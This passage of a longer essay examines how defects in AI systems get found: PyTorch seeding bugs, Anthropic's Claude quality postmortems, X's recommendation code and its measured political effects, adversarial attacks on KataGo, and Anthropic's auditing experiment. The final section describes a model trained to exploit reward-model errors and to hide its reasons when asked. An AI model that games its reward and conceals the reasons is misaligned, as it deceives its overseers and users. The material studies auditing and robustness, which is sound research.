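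*the quest for prng* credits Tanel Pärnamaa with showing how common this was. He downloaded more than 100,000 public projects that use PyTorch and kept those that used NumPy's random numbers with several processes. Over 95 percent of these had the problem, and he also found it in PyTorch's official tutorial and in code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. We don't know how much worse it made their models. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, commented that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse".

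The forum thread calls the behavior a well-documented "gotcha" rather than a bug, and *the quest for prng* argues that it is a feature. Both may be right about PyTorch, but the projects still had a bug, because their developers wanted different crops and got repeated ones. A reader could study every line of such a project and miss the bug unless they also knew how PyTorch starts its processes.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

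Anthropic does not publish the code that runs its language model Claude, so users can notice a problem but cannot look for its cause in the code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The company opened an investigation in late August, found three bugs and removed them between 2 and 18 September.

One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The most difficult bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes made Claude overlook the most likely next token.

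Engineers had unknowingly hidden the compiler bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared, but only for some batch sizes and models, and its behavior could change when debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Because the three bugs overlapped, some users saw bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

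Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the company's programming assistant that should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. It instead deleted reasoning at every later step of the session, which made Claude forgetful. Several human and automated reviewers had approved the change, and it passed the tests. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, and credits users who sent in specific examples.

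If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, reading them would not have revealed the misdirected requests, because the weights don't include Anthropic's servers. But someone running a downloaded copy of the model could have asked it and Anthropic's service the same questions and shown that the service gave worse answers.

### From symptom to cause

In most of these cases, somebody saw a result that looked wrong and only then searched the code. Publishing the code made that search much faster. The Hans did not work for Hugging Face, yet they published a cause and a fix eleven days after Marie's report. Limozin and colleagues wrote a fix for DeepSpeed themselves, and its developers accepted it. Once Pärnamaa knew the pattern, he could check thousands of other people's projects for it.

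But people can't tell how much a bug matters just by reading the code. Limozin and colleagues needed 15 training runs to fill the table above, and the effect of the wrong average is still uncertain. Correcting a library also doesn't fix models already trained with it. Someone with only a model's weights has no practical way to tell which average was used in training. To find out, they would need the training code, the exact versions of the libraries and the number of parts in each batch.

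## X's recommendation system: code published without the data

A faulty line of code caused the wrong average in the training libraries. An unintended consequence may have no such line, because the harm appears only when people use the program. X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a good test case because the company has published code for its recommendation system several times and outside researchers have measured the system's effects on users.

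### How a post reaches the feed

The "For You" feed is the first thing most users see when they open X. X (2026) describes in the notes to its code how the current system fills it:

1. It gathers recent posts from the accounts a user follows and searches the rest of X for others. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose lists match the user's best.
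2. It drops posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from blocked accounts.
3. A model called Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying, pausing over it or blocking its author.
4. It multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts those of accounts the user doesn't follow.
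5. It takes the posts with the highest scores and removes spam, violence and deleted posts.

X calls the fixed numbers in step 4 "weights", but "multipliers" is a clearer name because people choose them. The numbers in the example below are invented, except that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that ratio from X's August 2026 settings.

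```
                   like   reply   copy link   block
multiplier            1      10          40     −50

cousin's photo      30%      2%        0.1%      0%
   0.30 + 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.00  =  0.54

political insult     2%     10%        0.5%    0.4%
   0.02 + 1.00 + 0.20 − 0.20  =  1.02
```

The insult goes first because this user tends to argue with such posts. If another user rarely argues and has only a 1 percent chance of replying to the insult, the same code and multipliers give it a score of 0.12, and the photo goes first.

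### What the company published

Twitter's first release, on 31 March 2023, contained 322,724 lines of code in 4,541 files, according to Sourcegraph's *Liveblog* (2023). Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, proposed as an "acid test" that independent third parties should be able to determine, with reasonable accuracy, what users will probably see (quoted in Gorilla Sun's *Everything we learned about the Twitter algorithm so far*). But Twitter had decided not to release the training data or the model weights, according to its announcement, reproduced in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). Igor Brigadir's guide *awesome twitter algo* lists further gaps, including the settings, the moderation code and the advertising code.

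In January 2026, X published a different system. Paul, in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*, puts it at just under 10,000 lines. The two releases cover different parts, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. X also says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and lets a model based on Grok, its sister company's language model, learn what each user wants. Decisions that programmers used to write in code are now in the model's weights. This makes the code shorter, but readers learn less from it about which posts will rank highest.

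| Release | What X published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code; the scoring formula, in a separate place | Model weights, training data, most moderation code |
| January 2026 | Code for the Grok-based system | Trained model, multipliers |
| May 2026 | A small trained model and a program to run it | Exact multipliers, thresholds, age limits |
| August 2026 | Filters, model settings, working multipliers | The Grok systems that predict rule violations |

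In January, Musk promised to publish all the code and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops*. X's notes of 15 May, sixteen weeks after the January release, mention no update in between. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* criticised the May version for still lacking the exact multipliers. The small model in the May release has only two layers, so its rankings may differ a lot from those of the model that serves users.

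The release of 13 August was 10 to 15 times larger than the one before and did include the multipliers, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. The company's reason, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, is that spammers could use them to get around the rules. X let outside researchers train and run Phoenix before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). If they had to train it, they presumably did not have the weights that X uses. Nothing in the announcements suggests that X released the user records used to train those weights either.

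### What readers learned

Readers of the 2023 code quickly found that Twitter favored paying subscribers. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research center CSMaP, reports that a subscription could double a tweet's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among followers. Within hours someone had proposed a code change to reduce the boost. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommendation systems, pointed out that American regulators might require Twitter to label boosted tweets as advertising if the boost counted as paid promotion.

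Reading the code revealed that subscribers' tweets got a higher score, but not how much this increased their audiences. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A doubled score doesn't mean twice as many readers. If a tweet moves up a few places, more people may react to it, and the system then shows it to still more people. But if the tweet was already at the top, a higher score may make no difference. Only Twitter could know the average effect, and only if it had run an experiment.

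Narayanan considered the scoring formula the most important part of the release, but it wasn't in the code. Twitter changed the formula's multipliers so often that it stored them elsewhere and published them separately. Twitter had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote. He was pleased that signs of dislike, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", counted heavily, since users could improve their feeds that way. He also thought the formula ignored passive behavior such as pausing over a tweet, which he welcomed because people can't help looking at low-quality content.

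Even a published formula leaves some room for interpretation. Milli, Carroll and their colleagues, whose study of Twitter comes next, list staying on a tweet for at least two minutes among the ten predicted reactions in the April 2023 formula. Perhaps Narayanan didn't consider a two-minute stay passive. The 2026 code leaves less doubt, because it shows that X predicts "dwell", the behavior Narayanan hoped it would ignore.

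Readers of the code could not find out why Twitter had shown a particular tweet to a particular person, because that required the trained models, which Twitter kept private to protect its users. Narayanan adds that data matters much more than code here, because two different programs trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one program trained on two different sets of data. Researchers made a similar complaint about the January 2026 release in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

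### Anger in the feed

The best evidence about the feed's effects comes from researchers who did not need the code. In February 2023, a month before the code was first released, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the live service with 806 American users, as reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had chosen for them, while hiding the tweets from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. The participant then rated all twenty or so tweets in random order. Because each participant rated both sets, the differences between them can't be due simply to angry people following angry accounts.

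The table shows how the tweets Twitter chose differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the newest tweets varied. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
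| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterward | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The system chose angrier political tweets than users would have seen without it, and users said they wanted these tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. The system predicted users' reactions, as its designers intended, but those reactions differ from what users say they want.

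One possible correction is to rank tweets by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same twenty or so tweets per person this way, anger and overall hostility fell, mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A platform that can choose from millions of tweets might do better.

The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 survey, and a larger share were Democrats (56 percent compared with 43 percent). They rated each tweet separately at a single moment, so we can't tell from these figures whether anyone's opinions changed for long.

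### Opinions after seven weeks

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for longer-term effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. At the end, the 4,965 remaining participants answered questions about politics.

Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions. Of those who switched, 25.2 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively, and more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties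 did not measurably change.

Switching the ranking *off* changed none of these answers by more than about one percentage point among the 3,759 people who had started with the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the ranking introduces people to accounts they keep following after it is gone. About 11.7 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, against 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. The chronological feeds of people who had switched also contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't.

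The differences on individual measures are only moderately certain, with about a 2 percent probability of arising by chance if the feed had no effect. The evidence is stronger for the combined measure of political attitudes, where that probability is 0.4 percent. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also react differently from those who hadn't, which could explain part of the asymmetry. X has since replaced the system with one based on Grok, so the experiment provides little evidence about the new one.

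A reader of the 2023 formula could hardly have predicted any of this, because it included reactions such as likes and replies but nothing about political parties. Readers of the published code can't rule out a deliberate preference either, since Twitter withheld the trained models and most of the moderation code. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that the ranking already favored right-wing content years before Musk bought the company, which is some evidence that a deliberate preference isn't the whole explanation. Users and the owner might also disagree about whether the shift is a defect, since many users would want it corrected if they knew about it and the owner might not.

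### Is there really no line to blame?

By August 2026, a study of 715 American users had found that X tended to amplify posts that conflicted with the users' own stated values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that posts from accounts the users followed did reflect those values, so the ranking seemed to be responsible. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, suggested that X weighted replies much more heavily than likes, although replies made up less than 7 percent of interactions.

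Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply predictor was the largest contributor and that the company had known people who replied angrily were being shown more of the same. He said that in July X had made the reply prediction count 15 times as much for a friend's post, and that this cut such content by an order of magnitude. In the invented example, the change would raise the cousin's photo's score from 0.54 to 3.34, far above the insult's.

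The code does have something to do with the problem. If Bier is right, X greatly reduced the harm by changing one setting. But someone who read "reply: 10" before the feed went live would have had no good reason to call it a mistake. The same number would promote conversation in a group of friends. It promotes anger only if users often reply to posts they hate and the model has learned which posts those are. So people needed evidence about users to detect the defect, even though changing the multiplier is a good way to repair it.

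A researcher who knows from the published code that replies count heavily can look for angry replies first instead of testing dozens of possible causes. The code also helps outsiders check what the company claims. X published its working settings a few weeks after the change Bier described, so anyone can look for the friend boost in them. To check his claim about the order of magnitude, outsiders would have to collect people's feeds again, which no one independent of X seems to have done yet.

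Anyone looking for defects would also need to know that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to compare the published code with what X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The researchers who trained Phoenix before the August release showed that the published program works, but not that X uses it. X's new "Under the Hood" page may help a little. It tells users whether X has put labels on their posts that limit who sees them, so they can compare their own case with the published rules. For now, X offers the page only to a random selection of accounts at least a year old.

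### Would the data have been enough?

If researchers had also had the weights and users' records, they could have rerun the ranking for millions of people and counted the angry posts. They would probably have found the amplification of anger faster than Milli and colleagues did, and with a far better sample. They could also have changed the reply multiplier and seen which posts moved up.

The records show only what people did under the ranking they had. Finding out what they would have believed after seven weeks with a different ranking requires an experiment that assigns them one. Comparing existing users of the two feeds wouldn't be enough. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more likely to be white and more likely to be college graduates, so their opinions might differ for reasons unrelated to the feed.

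Even with a company's full cooperation, researchers can miss a ranking system's political effects. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to switch some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from switching the ranking off on X either. If they hadn't also tested switching it on, they might have concluded that the ranking had no political influence. Facebook may differ from X, but the Meta study couldn't show what happens when people first start using a ranked feed.

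The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand more than code. It requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits and to give approved researchers access to data on risks to society, which Narayanan named in 2023 as a source of hope. In January 2025 the European Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and for access to some technical interfaces. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes. Tech Labari's *What You Need To Know About X’s New Algorithm*, an article written with AI and so a weak source, says that the preservation order now runs through 2026. These documents could be more useful than another code release if they include the results of X's own experiments, because X can assign feeds at random to far more people than any outside researcher can pay to take part.

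## KataGo: a fully published Go program with an unnoticed weakness

X published its code without the models and data that outsiders needed, but KataGo's developer, David Wu, has published almost everything. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, and anyone can download its code, its weights, the games it trained on and older versions of its network. In late 2022 researchers showed that a program too weak to beat an amateur could defeat KataGo in 97 percent of games, usually by capturing a large group of stones that formed a ring.

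Wu first released KataGo in February 2019 and began training it to handle the ring in mid-December 2022, about three years and nine months later. By then, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyze games. As far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Somebody may have seen KataGo misjudge a ring, but it wasn't known that a player could reliably make this happen.

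### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

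In this diagram, X is a black stone and O is a white one. The letters *a* and *b* mark empty points.

```
.  O  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  a  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  b
.  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

The black ring has one liberty left, at *b*. On White's turn, White can capture all sixteen black stones by playing there, but on Black's turn, Black can save the ring by playing at *a*, which captures the eight white stones inside. An amateur can learn to see this quickly. KataGo often leaves such a ring undefended until it is too late to save. In the games it lost this way, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

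Wu has suggested that the weakness comes from how the network counts liberties. The network seems to pass information about liberties along a group from stone to stone. In a ring, this information can return to where it started, and the network may be unable to tell that it has already counted those liberties. The ring in the diagram would then appear to have two liberties after two laps and three after three. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why the network rates large rings as very safe whatever their real situation. Such rings are also rare in normal play, so KataGo's training gave it few chances to correct the error.

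### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network proposes moves and estimates who is winning. The search tries out the promising moves several turns ahead and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is better than any human when it searches more than 128 positions per move.

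They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo's network from June 2022. The training worked like this:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against KataGo.
2. It searches ahead much as KataGo does. When the search reaches a turn that belongs to KataGo, it asks KataGo's own network for the move.
3. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
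4. Once it wins more than half of its games (three quarters in the later stages), it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo.

The opponent in the first of the 28 stages was a small early network without search, and in the last it was the June 2022 network searching 131,072 positions per move.

In step 2, the adversary must be able to submit any position to the network and get its proposed moves. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. It is more than black-box access to the finished program, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the weights. Step 4 also needed the old networks, which a developer could easily have left unpublished.

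The stages matter because an adversary that played only against full-strength KataGo would lose every game and learn little. The fuzzers that missed FFmpeg's bug also learned little from their failed attempts, but the adversary could first measure its progress against weaker versions of KataGo.

The first adversary exploited a different weakness. In Go a player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. This adversary got KataGo to pass while the score still favored the adversary, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. It needed only 0.13 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo, but it stopped working once KataGo searched even 32 positions per move. The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could hardly ever pass before the end, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. The repair introduced another defect. When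 passing was the best move, the program had to make a move that lost stones instead. The researchers discovered this when another adversary won by exploiting it.

Training a new adversary against the repaired program produced the ring attack, which also works on the original KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games when the original KataGo played without search, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

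More search helps only to a limited extent because the search relies on the network's evaluations. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends little computation on moves that would save it. The adversary also learned to hide the danger better. A Go expert on the team compared games against versions of KataGo with less and more search. The ring fell about six moves after KataGo's last chance to win in the games with less search, and about eight moves after it in the games with more. The team also had KataGo search a billion positions from each of five losing positions, and it chose a losing move every time.

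Training the adversary took 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor for data centers, or about six years. That was 14 percent of Wang and colleagues' minimum estimate for training KataGo. A later estimate for KataGo lowers the share to 10 percent. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about half as long, already won 94 percent of its games against the repaired program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Finding the weakness therefore took a lot of computing for a hobbyist, but much less than training KataGo.

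The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but nearly any amateur can beat the adversary. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. Researchers knew that self-play can go wrong in games like rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy is best against all others, but some had argued that this problem matters less in games like Go as players get better.

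### The weakness in other programs

Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary, without further training, against two other published programs that play above human level. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did far better after he studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), which calls him an amateur, describes the strategy as simple enough to teach. He places a small group and gets the program to surround it, which creates the ring. Then he surrounds the ring and secures the capture before the program defends. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

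Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that a stranger had set up. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move.

The adversary probably did worse than Pelrine against Leela Zero because it kept predicting KataGo's moves, and Leela Zero plays different ones. Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it. Other people later used the same idea against FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, which has not published its code.

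### Three attempts at a repair

Wu had already repaired several earlier weaknesses in Go programs by hand. Neural networks often misread "ladders", long chases across the board that beginners learn early, so KataGo's code now works out ladders separately and gives the network the answer. The same fix would be harder for rings. A short program could tell whether a group forms a ring, but whether an opponent can capture the group depends on the stones around and inside it.

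Wu instead changed the training. He spent several hours choosing positions from the adversary's games and started about 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from them. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 6 percent of its games against a new network without search, and none of 400 when the network used search. But the weakness remained, and testing with only the old attack would have missed it. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games when the network searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

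In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense for longer and tried two more. The table includes the earlier results for comparison. "Cost" means the computing used for the adversary as a share of that used for the program it attacked.

| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
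| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, same defense | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024, same defense | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, same defense | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figures from 2023 to 2024 show that more than a year of practice on ring positions had not removed KataGo's weakness. In February 2024 Wu had added positions from the two newest attacks, but the adversary that beat the May 2024 network made a larger, more oblong ring. The figures rose over this period, but each adversary was different and had a different amount of training, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo got worse.

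One of those two attacks didn't use a ring. It won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move, though it did worse against deeper searches. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then tries to capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

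For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds but still lost most games to the last one at 4,096 positions per move. They then tested KataGo against a separate adversary that had not played the intermediate versions. With 5 percent of the computing, it won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the defense gave some protection. The defense also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the undefended June 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against the defended one.

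The third defense tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails when the group is large. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans, but a ring attack still beat it in 78 percent of games. The amount of computation listed for this attack in the table looks very large because it includes the original adversary's training, and the transformer's own training was short. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against it at 512 positions per move.

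Convolution is therefore not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the situations it handles badly. They haven't tested this. They also mention another team's network that combined the two types, which handled ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

None of these defended programs avoided the losing moves as reliably as an amateur, who could do so almost every time. Humans find the variations hard to tell apart and simply capture the stones inside the ring. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. Wu has kept developing KataGo and published a release in August 2026, so a current network may be harder to beat.

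OpenBSD's developers could add the missing check on a number and know why the crash would no longer happen, but nobody can correct the rule for rings in KataGo's weights. Developers can only train the network on more examples, hope that it learns the general rule, and then test it against a newly trained adversary to find out whether it did. This is slow. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

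### Looking for the cause in the weights

Because KataGo's weights are public, Wang and colleagues could also examine what happens inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. The change hardly affected the game, but it greatly changed KataGo's evaluation.

They compared the network's internal numbers for the two positions. In layer 26 of about 40, a few sets of numbers differed strongly across the whole board. The same sets differed between the June 2022 network and one that Wu had trained on ring positions. When they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, the difference disappeared.

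The researchers know roughly where in the network the problem shows up, but not how it arises. They warn that layer 26 may only pass on an error from earlier layers. They also had to know about rings before they could build the pairs of whole and broken ones. Someone who opened the weights in 2019 would have seen millions of numbers and had no reason to make that comparison.

### Did publication make the difference?

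KataGo's published code contained no mistake that a reader could have corrected to remove the weakness. The code trained the network as Wu intended, but the network learned to misjudge rings. A reader could have seen from the code that KataGo learns from games against itself, which might have made an expert suspicious, but could not have seen this error there.

Supporters of openness can reply that the researchers succeeded *because* KataGo is open. The researchers used its training code to build the adversary, its old networks as practice opponents, and its current network as the target. A customer of an online Go service could hardly have done the same. The adversary played about a million training games. If it made 125 moves per game and searched 600 positions for each move, it searched about 75 billion positions, and for many of them it needed KataGo's network to compute a move.

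I think this reply is mostly right, but it needs two qualifications.

Researchers with inside access can run the same kind of search on a closed program. At about the same time, another team trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero, an earlier Go program. The adversary won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero searched 800 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues could not test that copy, and their estimates of its strength range from the level of a top-300 player to slightly above the best human. Wu and many others confirmed the ring attack on KataGo on their own computers.

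Publication alone also wasn't enough to expose the weakness. The network was available to everyone for years, but ordinary use did not reveal the problem, because few people would deliberately play badly for a hundred moves to see whether KataGo protects a ring. Finding it took a team with a suitable method and thousands of days of computing. In the terms used earlier, the defect was detectable in principle from the start, but in practice only once somebody was willing to run that search.

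Tencent's secrecy did not protect FineArt from the attack, because people had learned it from KataGo, an open program with the same weakness. The attack also revealed to Tencent a defect that its engineers may not have known about. Publishing KataGo therefore helped people find a defect in a program that was never published, and gave a method to everyone who wanted to beat that program.

### Where Go is a poor model

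Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easy to defend. KataGo is far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program shouldn't have to play worse in normal games to resist attacks. They argue that if simple defenses fail even in Go, more open-ended systems will probably be harder to protect. This is reasonable as a warning, but several features of Go don't apply to a general AI system.

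If the cause is self-play, as they suspect, a language model that learned mainly from human text may not have a comparable weakness. It may have others, such as being vulnerable to the character strings that researchers computed with Vicuna and Llama 2.

Attacking a language model could take much more computing or much less. Ten percent of the computing used to train a leading model would be out of reach for nearly all outsiders. But an attacker who wants only one forbidden answer doesn't have to play a whole game well, and may need much less.

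The adversary also faced an opponent that never changed during a match. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for strange requests, block the user or update the model. An open-weight model is more comparable to KataGo, since an attacker can keep a copy and practice on it indefinitely.

The most important difference between Go and a language model's task is that a game of Go has a score. The adversary could play a million games without supervision because the rules always determined the winner. A similar search on a language model needs an automatic test for harmful answers, and it will miss any that the test doesn't recognize. If a model gave good answers throughout the search but for reasons its developers would object to, none of those answers would count as a win for the adversary.

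## Experiments in finding a hidden goal with and without full access

An auditor of a language model has nothing like the score of a Go game to judge it by, and may read thousands of sensible answers without meeting the one situation in which the model misbehaves. To test how well such audits work, researchers have put known defects into language models and asked people or other AI systems to find them. Because the researchers know the right answer and control what the auditors may use, these experiments come closest to a direct test of how much the weights and training data help.

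### A chatbot that exploits its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. They gave a model an unwanted goal that could also arise by accident during training. Developers ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, but ratings are expensive, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

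The experimenters invented 52 such mistakes and trained the chatbot on made-up documents describing them. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and answers that end by recommending a film. The experimenters then trained the chatbot to do what would supposedly raise its scores and to conceal why. The invented mistakes included a reason for concealment, which was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

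In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the chatbot from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. In one of their examples, the model explains photosynthesis, says that plants reach an efficiency of 3.5 percent "or roughly 1:28 odds", and then recommends some documentaries. When the user asks about the odds, a version from before the concealment training attributes them to the reward models, while the finished version replies that it simply finds odds helpful.

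The experimenters left five of the supposed mistakes out of the later training, and the model exploited those as well. This is why they say the model has a goal and not just a collection of habits.

### Four teams, three successes

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the original model. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They used sparse autoencoders (explained below), unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the goal.

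Supporters of full access would predict this result, but the experiment was small. Only one team worked without the weights and data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. Because that team lacked both, its failure doesn't show whether it needed the weights, the data, or both.

### Asking the model

Asking the chatbot about its goal stopped working after the concealment training. But that training covered only the chatbot's own replies, so auditors can try to make the model write other kinds of text. In one technique, they make it write the *user's* next message. In another, they have it continue an unfinished text that describes an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes and ends with "The root cause of these behaviors is that".

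With the original model, 1.2 percent of the invented user messages and 11.4 percent of the continuations revealed something about the reward models' mistakes. At the higher rate, an auditor who collected 40 continuations would almost certainly see at least one revealing one. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero. The second technique is also limited because an auditor can write a prompt like the one about chocolate only after noticing a symptom.

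Both techniques require more control over the text than a chat window allows, though neither uses the weights directly. A company decides whether its customers get that control, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it.

### Reading the model's internal activity

At each step, a language model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognize, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate the concepts. It learns a large collection of patterns, called features, and describes the model's activity as a sum of as few of them as possible.

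Here is a toy version with only two numbers and three features.

```
cooking = (1, 0)     law = (0, 1)     films = (1, 1)

activity (3, 3)  =  3 × cooking + 3 × law
                 =  3 × films
```

Both descriptions are correct, but the autoencoder favors the shorter one and produces "films". People or another language model, not the autoencoder, name each feature after looking at the texts in which it is active.

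In the replicated chatbot, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active whenever the model exploited one of the supposed mistakes, whether by adding a film, a decimal place or a country's population. The same feature was active on the made-up documents about reward models. This suggests that the model connects these habits to a common cause, which nobody could see from any single answer.

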